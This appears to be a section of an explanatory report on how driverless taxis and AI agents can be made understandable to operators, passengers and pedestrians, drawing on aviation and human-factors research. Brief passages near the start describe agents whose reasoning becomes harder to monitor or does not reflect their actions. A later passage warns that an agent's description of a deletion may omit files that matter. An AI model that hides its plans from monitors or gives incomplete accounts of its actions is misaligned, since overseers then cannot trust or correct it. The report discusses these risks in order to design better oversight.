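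According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), most methods for driving models measure or encourage agreement between a model's stated reasons and its actions, while guaranteed limits come mainly from rule-based programs outside the model. In a driverless taxi, such a program could block any path that enters an occupied crossing, whatever reason the model gives, and log the rule it applied. The passenger's screen could then show that rule as the reason for the stop.

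AI agents often write out their reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a test that replaces one step of this reasoning with a contradictory one and runs the agent again from there. Suppose an agent booking a refundable hotel room writes "Hotel A allows free cancellation", and the tester changes this to "Hotel A does not allow cancellation". If the agent still books Hotel A, the step may have had no influence on the choice. The agent may instead have gone back to the hotel's website and corrected the false statement, so the tester has to read the new steps before calling the original reasoning unfaithful.

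Companies also monitor agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a plan to get around a restriction. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. A written plan to break a rule is still a good reason to stop an agent, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the agent will follow the rules.

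## Giving operators what they need in time to act

A true explanation can still fail to help a remote operator if it reaches her too late, takes too long to read or leads her to accept a mistake. Researchers were studying people who supervise automatic machinery in factories and cockpits long before driverless taxis existed, and a taxi control room is likely to share many of the problems they found.

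### How operators lose track of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what happens when engineers automate an industrial process and leave a person to deal with whatever goes wrong. Designers often automate because they think people are unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Operators seldom practise those tasks, so their skills fade. After months of watching, an operator who used to run the process smoothly may make it swing back and forth when she takes over. She then has trouble telling whether the machine is faulty or she has misjudged a correction. Something has usually gone wrong by the time she takes over, so she needs more skill than when she ran the process by hand.

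She also knows less about what is happening at that moment. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for this and must act on very little information.

Even a highly motivated person can't keep her attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, so telling her to watch more carefully won't solve the problem. Making her keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. A taxi operator who relies on alerts may never look at a taxi driving towards a flooded road if its software hasn't raised one.

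van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe this as a conundrum: the more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice a problem and intervene effectively. Better technology has not removed the difficulty. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields and found that machines had become faster and more reliable since Bainbridge wrote, but that the ironies remained.

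Operators can also misunderstand what automation is doing even when it works as designed. A mode is a setting that determines how a system responds, so the same button can have different effects in different modes. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes Boeing researchers who said a typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes. They found that some pilots wrongly assumed every vertical navigation mode took its target altitudes from the flight plan.

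In a simple device, only the user changes the mode, but an aircraft's flight management system also changes modes by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argue that pilots therefore have to anticipate the next mode as well as know the current one.

Sarter and Woods describe a crash at Bangalore in 1990. Pilots could activate a mode called OPEN DESCENT in at least three ways, including by selecting a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. By their account, the pilot did this without realising how close he was to the target. The engines went to idle, and the automation maintained the selected speed by descending steeply, regardless of the altitude limits in the flight plan. The crew discovered this only ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

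Surprises were common on ordinary flights too. Sarter and Woods surveyed Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. Of the 135 who replied, about two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they didn't understand. Only 15% of the pilots surveyed replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to do so.

Their simulator study avoided that problem by giving all 20 pilots the same difficulties. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward, so a pilot who pulls them back also has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step. One of the four who answered correctly was following what he thought was standard procedure and didn't know the reason for it.

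Later in the flight, the researchers cut off the glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indicator disappeared from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. A display should therefore signal a failure by adding something, not just by removing an indicator.

Sarter and Woods blame both gaps in the pilots' understanding and displays that don't make the automation's behaviour clear. Each makes the other worse, because a pilot who gets poor feedback can't discover that her understanding is wrong. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots have even less chance of understanding a function that their manuals leave out, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

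Driverless taxis could cause the same confusion. Suppose a "go on" button means "continue when the crossing is clear" if the taxi has stopped for a pedestrian, but "follow the path I have drawn, now" if it has asked for help around an obstacle. An operator who has just helped one taxi around a skip could press the button for another that has stopped for a pedestrian, and expect it to move immediately. The simplest remedy is to give the two commands separate buttons with different names.

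### Two frameworks for an operator's display

Johnson and colleagues set out a framework with three elements in 2014, as part of a method called coactive design. Observability means that the operator can see the system's status and what it has detected. Predictability means that she can anticipate its actions well enough to plan her own. Directability means that she can change what it does. According to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, the US Defense Science Board in 2016 listed low observability, predictability and directability among the barriers to human trust in autonomous systems.

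*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out the other framework, often shortened to SAT, for the US Army. Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. The framework has a level of information to support each part. Level 1 covers the system's current state and action, level 2 its reasons, and level 3 the outcomes it projects, with their uncertainty.

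The table applies both frameworks to the taxi that has stopped for a child behind a parked car, out of view of the operator's camera.

| Element | What the operator's display offers |
|---|---|
| Observability | "Stopped at crossing", an outline around the detected person, and a warning that the car blocks the camera's view |
| Predictability | "Will move off once the crossing has been clear for two seconds" |
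| Directability | Buttons for "keep waiting" and "pull over", with "go on" locked while the sensors detect somebody in the taxi's path |
| SAT level 1 | "Stopped at crossing" |
| SAT level 2 | "Giving way to person behind parked car, left" |
| SAT level 3 | "Wait: probably clear in 5 to 20 seconds. Go on now: may hit a person. Detection 80% certain." |

A display built only on the SAT levels might explain the stop perfectly but give the operator no safe way to respond. One built on observability, predictability and directability gives her the controls, but not necessarily the reason for the stop. The taxi company should probably use the SAT levels to decide which reasons to show and the other framework to design the controls. It also needs to test the 80% figure, which helps the operator only if about 80% of such detections are correct.

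The operator could see the level 2 message first and open the rest if she needs it. Showing everything at once would be a mistake. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warns that dashboards meant to explain how an AI system works add complexity, which can weaken human control.

The frameworks also help diagnose the January 2026 incident in Austin, in which a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a correctly stopped Waymo car past a school bus. The car's question did not indicate that answering "No" would have this effect. A level 3 message would have included that consequence. Waymo could also have required a second person to confirm any answer that overrode an apparently correct stop for a bus. This check would delay a stationary car by a few seconds, whereas a wrong answer could put a child at risk.

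### The time budget for a takeover

Some systems rely on a person to take over while the vehicle is moving, from the driver's seat or remotely. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), the vehicle travels 120 metres during a four-second takeover. If the operator first spends two seconds reading an explanation, it travels another 60 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared adds 75 metres, for a total of 255 metres. An automatic system that reacts in half a second and brakes equally hard would stop the vehicle in 90 metres.

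The calculation can be turned around to find how long she has to read. If the hazard is D metres away when the alert sounds, v is the speed, a is the braking rate and t is the time she needs to take over, then

reading time = (D − v²/(2a))/v − t

If a vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second and the hazard is 200 metres away, the operator has less than 0.2 seconds left to use an explanation. At 12 metres per second, a common city speed, the operator has nearly 12 seconds. Slowing down early therefore gives the operator this extra time and also shortens the stopping distance.

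A cautious estimate would be longer than four seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers in a simulator who were under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Drivers might react faster in a real emergency, but they could move the controls before they understand the situation. A remote driver also has to wait for the video to reach her and for her commands to reach the vehicle. A vehicle at highway speed travels nine metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds.

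Bainbridge concludes that very fast failures need a reliable automatic response, and that if people can't provide one and can't accept the consequences of failure, they should not build the process. The system should also stop itself where stopping is simple and cheap. A driverless taxi company, for example, should not rely on a remote operator for emergency braking.

### What to explain before, during and after an event

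How long an operator has to act determines when each kind of explanation is useful. She must already know anything she needs to react within a few seconds. Before a shift, she should learn what each mode does, which situations the current software handles badly and what the taxi will do if she does nothing. She should also learn about the day's hazards, such as a street festival or a software update that changes how the taxis approach roadworks.

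During an event, a message must be short enough to read in the time left. Most adults read about four words a second, so they can read about eight in two seconds. "Person behind parked car, left" takes little more than one second to read and includes where the driver should look. A driver can hear a spoken warning while watching the road. If there isn't time for even a short warning, the system should act first and explain later.

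The wording of a message matters as well as its length. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat et al., 2022) found that explanations describing the situation had a more positive effect on participants than explanations telling them what to do. The taxi's operator can check "person behind parked car" against the video, but she can only obey or refuse "do not proceed". Bainbridge notes that people respond more slowly when they follow advice than when they work out a sequence of actions themselves. An instruction still makes sense when the operator has only one possible action and no time to check the message.

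Once the taxi has stopped safely, the operator can take longer because she no longer has to act within its braking distance. She might replay the last ten seconds, see which object caused the stop and compare the likely results of waiting and pulling over. How long she can take depends on the risk of standing still, so she can take minutes if the taxi is in a parking bay but not if it is on a level crossing.

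After the event, the operator can read a full account of what the software detected, which alternatives it rejected and how her own command affected the result. This lets her correct a mistaken idea of the system before it matters again. Detailed explanations such as Shapley values or counterfactuals also belong here, because nobody could use them during a four-second takeover. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's objectives for AI also cover the timing of explanations.

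### What experiments show about transparency and workload

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested whether more information helps people judge a system's advice. Participants used a computer to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of each eight missions, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence reports.

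Anyone who always accepted the agent's first choice would have been right only five times out of eight. As transparency increased, participants performed better and trusted the agent more. Their workload and response times did not increase, although earlier research had found that both could. Since performance rose along with trust, participants were not accepting more of the agent's advice without thinking.

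However, the study's design made checking unusually worthwhile. The agent was wrong in 37.5% of missions, which gave participants a strong reason to stay alert, and they had outside information to compare with its reasoning. A taxi might be wrong in one request out of a thousand, and an operator who has accepted the first 500 may stop checking.

van de Merwe and colleagues looked for the same effects across many experiments. They screened 1,575 papers from 2000 to the start of 2021 and kept 17 experiments on safety-critical work. More than half were military, and only two concerned cars. Overall, transparency tended to help. The clearest results came from people who responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. In those roles, transparency seemed to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to mental workload.

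The review does not make the same claim for people who only monitor. This fits Bainbridge's argument, since an explanation can't help somebody who isn't looking at the screen. The review also found that results varied with the task and with how well designers integrated the information into the main display. An earlier review of five experiments found that more transparency did not consistently improve performance. The experiments are hard to combine because researchers who use the SAT model disagree about which information belongs at which level.

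In a later experiment, described in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 professional ships' navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation that draws on this work, reports effects on situation awareness and task performance but not on mental workload. Navigators have expert knowledge of traffic at sea, so these results may not apply to a new taxi operator who can't yet tell a sensible reason from a poor one.

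Explanations add to the workload when the operator has to do the whole job anyway. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operator still made every decision and also had to check the computer's. A taxi operator would be in the same position if she inspected the full video before each answer and also had to read a paragraph about what the software detected. The explanation should replace part of her search by showing her where to look.

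*Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026) summarises research in which people perform best at a moderate workload. They become bored and inattentive when they have too little to do, and make more mistakes when they have too much. Reducing an operator's work as far as possible can therefore make her perform worse. She might want fuller explanations at three in the morning than in the evening rush hour.

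### When explanations cause overreliance

The most worrying result comes from a study of ordinary decisions rather than vehicle control. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people classified the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

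An average can hide the danger. Suppose an operator receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 |
| With explanations | 72 of 80 | 11 of 20 | 81 |

With the explanations, the operator makes one more correct decision overall but accepts three more wrong recommendations. If refusing good advice only delays a taxi, while accepting bad advice sends it towards a child, the explanations have made the service more dangerous. A company that counts only correct decisions might still conclude that they work, so testers should report the two kinds of mistake separately.

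The two experiments probably had different results because of what participants could check. Mercado and colleagues' participants had outside information that the agent's plan might not reflect, so seeing its reasoning could help them notice what it had missed. Bansal and colleagues' participants mostly had their own reading of the same text the AI was given. When they were unsure, a plausible reason could push them towards the AI's answer without giving them new evidence. The tasks, participants and displays also differed, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

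An explanation from the taxi is most likely to help if the operator can check it against something independent, such as a second camera or a report from the passenger. From "Road clear; left camera blocked" she can learn what the software could have missed, while "Road clear, 98% certain" gives her nothing to check. The company could also ask for her judgement before it shows her the taxi's recommendation, at least when the taxi has stopped and there is time. This would make her less likely to accept the recommendation automatically, but it would slow every call, so it makes more sense for risky decisions than routine ones.

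### Training operators

Even a good display only helps an operator who understands it. Sarter and Woods found that some pilots could recite the facts about a mode but couldn't use them in flight. They recommend practice in realistic scenarios, especially of the transitions between modes. Pilots who rely on a few familiar methods may never discover what they have misunderstood, so experienced staff also need to keep practising.

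Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impossible. A simple simulator can teach basic behaviour, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, so trainers should teach general strategies for diagnosing problems as well as responses to known faults. She adds that it makes little sense to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

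A taxi company could build its training from recorded calls. Trainees would watch each recording up to the moment of the alert, predict what the taxi will do and choose a command. Some recordings should include a false explanation, such as "road clear" when a cyclist is partly hidden behind a van, so that the instructor can count how often a trainee accepts one. After a software update, experienced operators should repeat the exercise with cases whose outcome has changed. Puscas raises the harder problem of systems that keep learning in use, which need training that keeps pace with them.

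Planting false explanations in live calls would be riskier. Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep people attentive, because operators will stop trusting it. They might then reject a true warning. The simulator lets operators see many failures in an afternoon without misleading them about how often failures occur on the street.

Training can't make up for an impossible task. Hollnagel and Dekker argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024) that the usual remedies, including training and procedures, can make problems worse. If operators regularly confuse two buttons, the company should change the buttons before adding more training.

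### One person supervising many vehicles or agents

A remote operator who helps 40 taxis can't follow all of them, so she responds to calls. Suppose each taxi calls once an hour on average and each call takes her a minute. She is busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If calls arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait:

wait = ρs/(1 − ρ)

Here s is the average time per call and ρ is the share of her time spent on calls. The table shows how much a small change in s affects the wait.

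| Effect of the explanation | Time per call | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 seconds | 67% | 2 minutes |
| Adds 15 seconds of reading | 75 seconds | 83% | 6 minutes 15 seconds |
| Saves 15 seconds of searching | 45 seconds | 50% | 45 seconds |

An experiment with one vehicle would show only a difference of 15 seconds in either direction. In a busy fleet, that difference determines whether passengers wait less than one minute or more than six. Companies should therefore test explanations at the workload they expect in service.

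The formula also assumes that calls are independent. After a power cut like the one in San Francisco, all 40 taxis might call at once. If each call took a minute, the last taxi would wait 39 minutes. Sharing calls among several operators evens out ordinary busy periods, but a citywide failure can overwhelm all of them. The display should group alerts with a common cause, such as "12 taxis stopped: traffic lights out", and let the operator send one command to the group after checking that it suits every taxi in it. Each taxi must also be able to wait safely without an answer.

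Hospital staff who watch many patients' heart rhythms from a central station face a similar problem. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (2026) describes screens with dozens of measurements and emergencies that take all of the staff's attention, which can leave the rest of a unit unmonitored. In a taxi control room, a collision could occupy one operator for an hour. The system should immediately transfer her other taxis to a colleague, without relying on her to remember them.

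Switching between vehicles is also a problem, because the operator knows nothing about a taxi's last few minutes when its call arrives. Sarter and Woods suggest displays that show an automated system's past and predicted behaviour. A short replay could give the taxi operator some of the context that Bainbridge's manual operators built up before their shifts.

*AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentary on Bainbridge's work, points out that people who supervise software agents face many of the same difficulties. Agents can also work much faster than anybody can read. If 30 agents each request approval every two minutes, their supervisor has four seconds for each request and will probably approve most of them without checking.

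Sarter and Woods discuss "management by consent", in which every member of a team, human or machine, has to agree to an input before it takes effect. They note that checking every input would defeat the purpose of sharing the work. A company using software agents could require consent only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records, sending money or publishing a document. A supervisor could review a sample of their other actions later.

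When an agent asks an operator for approval, the request should include the information she would need to refuse it. For example, "Delete 4,000 files; 12 opened this week; no backup" gives her a reason to look at the 12, while "Clean up old files?" encourages her to say yes. A separate program should take the file counts from the file system, because the agent's own description may leave out the files that matter.

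## Making behaviour clear to passengers and people nearby

A remote operator can learn how the taxi behaves from a manual and a simulator, and can check her screen when unsure. The woman at the crossing may never have seen a driverless car. She has about two seconds to decide whether to step out, with no driver to make eye contact or wave her across. She and the driver of the van behind the taxi have to judge what it will do from its movement.

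People already judge what an ordinary car will do from changes in its speed, path and position. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) cites studies which found that lights and sounds on the outside of vehicles can help, but that movement is the most consistent guide to what a car is about to do across different situations. Because a company can't train a whole city the way it trains its operators, it has to make the vehicle's movement easy to read.

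### Predictable motion and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two easily confused qualities, predictability and legibility. Motion is predictable if it matches what observers expect when they already know the robot's goal. It is legible if observers who don't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the start of the movement.

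Suppose two cups stand side by side and a robot arm reaches for the one on the right. A straight reach is the most predictable, because anyone who knows the goal would expect it. But for the first half of that reach, someone who doesn't know the goal can't tell which cup the arm is reaching for. If the arm swings out to the right first, they can tell almost immediately, though the swing would look odd to someone who already knew the goal.

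The mathematics starts from the assumption that people expect robots to move efficiently. Each movement ξ has a cost C, which might combine its length, duration and jerkiness. If the observer knows the goal G, the probability she gives to a movement falls as its cost rises:

P(ξ | G) ∝ e^(−C(ξ))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The most predictable movement is therefore the cheapest one that reaches the goal.

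An observer who doesn't know the goal has to reason in the other direction. For each possible goal, she combines how likely the movement so far would be with how likely she thought that goal was beforehand:

P(G | ξ so far) ∝ P(ξ so far | G) × P(G)

Legibility is the average probability she gives to the true goal, G*, while she watches, with more weight on the early moments:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

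The weight f(t) could be the time left before the movement ends. Suppose a taxi takes four seconds to approach a crossing, so the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. If a pedestrian is 95% sure from the first second that the taxi will stop, its legibility is 0.95. If she stays at 50% for three seconds and reaches 95% only in the last, its legibility is (4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.95)/10, or about 0.55. She ends up equally sure in both cases, but in the second she has little time left to use what she has learned.

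Experiments by Dragan and colleagues supported their prediction that the two qualities can conflict. In a follow-up, *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) tested a program that exaggerates a robot's movements to convey its goal, with a limit on how far they can depart from what people expect. Novices understood the robot's intentions significantly better when its movements stayed within the limit, but movements beyond it confused them and made them less confident about the goal. Later researchers compared several styles of movement and found no single best one. The best style seems to depend partly on how human-like the robot is.

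### Showing that the taxi will give way

Suppose the woman at the crossing thinks the taxi is equally likely to give way or to drive on. Then it slows gently. She believes that a taxi that is going to give way would slow like this 80% of the time, while a taxi that isn't would do so 30% of the time, perhaps for a speed bump. By Bayes' rule, her belief that it will give way rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

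If the taxi brakes early and firmly instead, the two likelihoods might be 0.9 and 0.05. Her belief then rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the 0.05, because taxis that drive on hardly ever brake firmly, while those that give way brake firmly only slightly more often than they slow gently. If the fleet often braked hard for shadows and then drove on, the 0.05 might rise to 0.45, and firm braking would raise her belief only to 0.67. Needless braking therefore makes every taxi in the fleet harder to predict, including those that brake for a good reason.

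Her starting belief matters too. If a taxi drove past her yesterday without stopping, she might start at 20%. Gentle slowing would then bring her only to 40%, while early firm braking would bring her to 82%.

Braking in a way that shows people the taxi is stopping takes longer and is less comfortable for passengers. If the taxi is travelling at 12 metres per second and is 40 metres from the crossing, the smoothest stop is steady braking at 1.8 metres per second squared, which takes 6.7 seconds. The taxi could instead brake at 3 metres per second squared for two seconds and then more gently. It would lose half its speed in those two seconds, compared with 30% in the smooth stop, but would take 9.3 seconds to stop.

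A passenger whose screen already shows that the taxi will stop expects it to brake smoothly. The harder braking that makes the stop clearest to the pedestrian is therefore less predictable to the passenger. It also leaves the van driver less room for error. The company has to find a compromise, and it should test each braking style on people in all three positions, because if it relied on the passenger's rating alone, it would choose the stop that is hardest for the pedestrian to recognise.

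### A proposal to measure predictability for ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is an international standard that covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the dangerous situation arises, and its controllability, meaning how well the driver can prevent harm by reacting in time. Controllability runs from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. Because this rating depends on a driver, engineers can't apply it as written to a driverless taxi.

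In June 2026, Shinde and colleagues proposed replacing the taxi's missing driver with two measurable properties. Transferability is the taxi's ability to switch to a fallback and reach a safe state in time. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate the taxi's next actions from its movement, its signals and the surroundings before they have to commit to a response. This definition of predictability covers both qualities that Dragan and colleagues separated, since a pedestrian has to infer that the taxi is giving way and then judge whether the rest of its braking fits with that. It doesn't require the taxi to drive like an average human, who may have dangerous habits.

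The measure of predictability has four parts.

| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual conformity | How unusual the movement is, according to a model of what people in that situation expect | A score of 0.02 means that only 2% of the movements the model expects are at least as unusual. |
| Intent clarity | How certain an observer could be about the next manoeuvre | The pedestrian's belief that the taxi will give way |
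| Signal consistency | Whether lights and movement agree, and how far ahead the signal comes | The indicator starts two seconds before the taxi changes lane. |
| Kinematic surprise | The number of abrupt movements without a known reason | The taxi brakes hard on an empty road. |

Intent clarity uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If there are k possible manoeuvres with probabilities p_1 to p_k, then

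clarity = 1 − H / log k, where H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_k log p_k)

Clarity is 0 when all the manoeuvres seem equally likely to the observer and 1 when the observer is certain of one. At the crossing, the belief of 0.73 gives a clarity of only 0.15, and the belief of 0.95 gives 0.70.

Certainty can be misplaced, however. A pedestrian who is 95% sure that the taxi will drive on, when it is about to stop, also gives a clarity of 0.70. The proposal therefore adds a condition on when the correct belief forms:

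t_θ ≤ t_decision − Δt_response

Here t_θ is the moment when the probability of the true manoeuvre first reaches a threshold θ, t_decision is when the other person has to commit, and Δt_response is the time she needs to respond. If a pedestrian has to commit after three seconds and needs one second to respond, her belief has to reach a threshold of 0.9 within the first two seconds. Early firm braking can achieve this, but gentle slowing that leaves her at 0.73 is not enough.

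Engineers then rate each part from P0 (within its limits) to P3 (a systematic failure), and the worst rating applies to the whole. A P2 raises the controllability class based on transferability alone by one step, and a P3 raises it by two, up to the maximum of C3. A taxi with a flawless fallback but behaviour that nobody can anticipate would therefore get C2.

It makes sense to record the four parts separately, because a late indicator and a jerky stop need different repairs. The exemption for justified surprises is harder to defend. If the taxi brakes hard for a child behind a parked car, the measure doesn't count the stop as a surprise, because there is a valid reason for it. But the van driver can't see the child, so the stop surprises him as much as a stop for a shadow would. A measure of what other people can anticipate shouldn't exempt such stops, though the exemption would be fair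 in judging whether the taxi should have braked.

Shinde and colleagues set no universal limits, because these depend on the place, the manoeuvre and the kind of observer. They call for studies with human observers, but would provisionally accept a computer model of the observer if the company states the uncertainty. They also warn against training a taxi to score well and then presenting the same scores as evidence of safety. A taxi trained to look decisive might commit to a manoeuvre so early that it could no longer safely abandon it. Their proposal is a set of research recommendations that has not been trialled on real roads, and they describe their rule for combining the classes as illustrative. British officials have separately drafted a principle on predictable driving.

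### Lights and text on the outside

A company could also add a display, such as a strip of light that pulses when the taxi is giving way. De Clercq and colleagues (2019), in *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles*, tested several such displays in virtual reality, including text, a smiley face and front brake lights. Their 28 participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. When a car was giving way, they felt safe for more of the time if it had a display. People don't have to learn a code to understand text, but it only helps those who know the language and are close enough to read it.

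Feeling safe in virtual reality is different from stepping in front of a real vehicle, so Clamann, Aubert and Cummings (2017) put displays on a van in *Evaluation of Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication Displays for Autonomous Vehicles*. They concluded that pedestrians were likely to rely more on familiar habits, such as judging the gap, than on the display. Displays may therefore help most when a vehicle's movement is ambiguous, and little when it is already clearly braking.

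People who learn to rely on a display may also trust it when it is wrong. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2022), by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, describes a pedestrian simulator in which participants got used to a display that correctly showed when cars would give way. In a later trial the display came on but the car didn't slow down, and some participants stepped out anyway. Operators over-rely on software that is usually right in the same way. A simple precaution is to light the display only once the taxi has begun to brake, so that the signal confirms that the taxi is already slowing.

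Real streets also have many vehicles and many observers. *Unveiling the Lack of Scalability in Research on External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Colley, Walch and Rukzio, 2020) points out that researchers have mostly studied one pedestrian facing one car. Suppose the taxi displays "Walk" for the woman at the kerb. A cyclist waiting to turn may think the message is for him, and the woman may step past the taxi into the path of a car in the next lane. "Stopping" is a better message because it describes only what the taxi is doing. Even so, if she has to cross in front of three vehicles and is 95% sure that each will give way, independently of the others, she can be only about 86% sure (0.95³) that all three will. She also has to look at three displays in the time she would have spent on one.

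Regulators have so far concentrated on a simpler signal that identifies a vehicle as driverless. According to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), NHTSA proposed in October 2026 to standardise cyan marker lamps for automated vehicles. The lamps would be optional, but any fitted would have to meet rules on position, colour, brightness and visibility. NHTSA cites an international survey in which more than 80% of drivers said they would like such a lamp. The lamp avoids the problem of several observers because its message is the same for everyone. But it doesn't show whether the taxi will stop, and while it remains optional, pedestrians can't assume that a car without one has a driver.

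### What passengers want explained

Passengers can read explanations of the car's behaviour on a screen or in an app, and they usually have more than two seconds to do so. Until recently, most researchers studied passengers in simulators or in cars with a hidden human driver. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people in China who had taken a robotaxi in the previous six months, and also drew on 22 of their own rides in three cities.

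The interviewees liked the consistent driving and the clear information about routes and prices, but they found gaps in what the service told them about timing, costs and how the car operated. They also complained about overcautious driving and fixed pick-up points, and were unsure what to do in an emergency. Some felt anxious because they had less control, while others felt safer than with a human driver because the car was cautious and obeyed the law. Among other improvements, they hoped for explanations and support in emergencies.

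All 18 interviewees were between 19 and 29 years old and had chosen to ride, so the interviews don't show what would reassure older passengers or people who refuse to get in. Sixteen had used the same service, Apollo Go. The interviews are better evidence of which problems exist than of how common each one is.

In *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026) note that people may take harmless but unusual behaviour for a threat if the vehicle doesn't communicate its intention well. They divide psychological safety into trust, perceived control, predictability and perceived support, and list explanations under both control and support. This suggests that messages can have two uses. "Stopping for a person at the crossing" makes the stop less surprising, while "You can ask for a stop at any time" gives the passenger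 some control. The framework is theoretical, and its worked scenario doesn't measure how much either message would help.

Passengers would soon ignore a self-driving taxi that explained every manoeuvre, so someone has to choose which ones to explain. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) proposes explaining an action only when it conflicts with what the passenger asked for. In the paper's simulation, a language model sorts a spoken request into "fast", "comfort" or "stop", and neural networks trained by trial and error control the car's speed. A second language model compares the car's action with the request, and a third writes a short explanation if the two conflict. A passenger who says she is late would get an explanation when the car brakes for a red light, but not when it speeds up on a clear road.

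Braoui and colleagues conclude that the explanations are most effective when safety delays or overrides a request. Explaining only in those cases keeps explanations few, but it leaves out a passenger who has asked for nothing. When the taxi brakes hard at the crossing, the braking doesn't conflict with any request, yet this is probably when she most wants a reason. The company could have the taxi also explain any abrupt braking and any stop longer than about 20 seconds. The researchers' system is a proof of concept on a simulated road with one lane in each direction, so it can't show whether real passengers would find the timing right.

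The explanations may not reflect how the network actually chose the speed, because the language models base them on the traffic situation, the request and the action rather than on the network's internal calculation. A reason logged during the decision would be a safer source for the passenger's message.

The best moment for an explanation depends on the manoeuvre. The taxi can announce a detour before it turns, so that the passenger doesn't think it is going the wrong way. An emergency stop leaves no time for that, so the explanation should come as soon as the car has stopped. Long stops need further messages, because the passenger first wants to know why the taxi stopped and then what she should do. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes a Waymo car that idled in the middle of a road during floods in November 2026 and told its rider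 to stay inside. Such an instruction is easier to follow with a reason and a time, such as "There is deep water ahead. Stay inside because traffic is passing. Help will arrive in about 12 minutes."

### Emergency crews and stopped vehicles

Police officers, firefighters and paramedics need more from the taxi than pedestrians do, because they may have to make it change what it is doing. On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles that it had documented several cases in which such vehicles drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond properly to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency rejected the excuse that these are rare "edge cases", called the failure a functional insufficiency, and summoned developers to meetings by the end of the month. The letter shows a pattern of failures, but readers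 can't work out the failure rate from it because it doesn't state how many cases there were or how many emergency scenes the vehicles passed without trouble.

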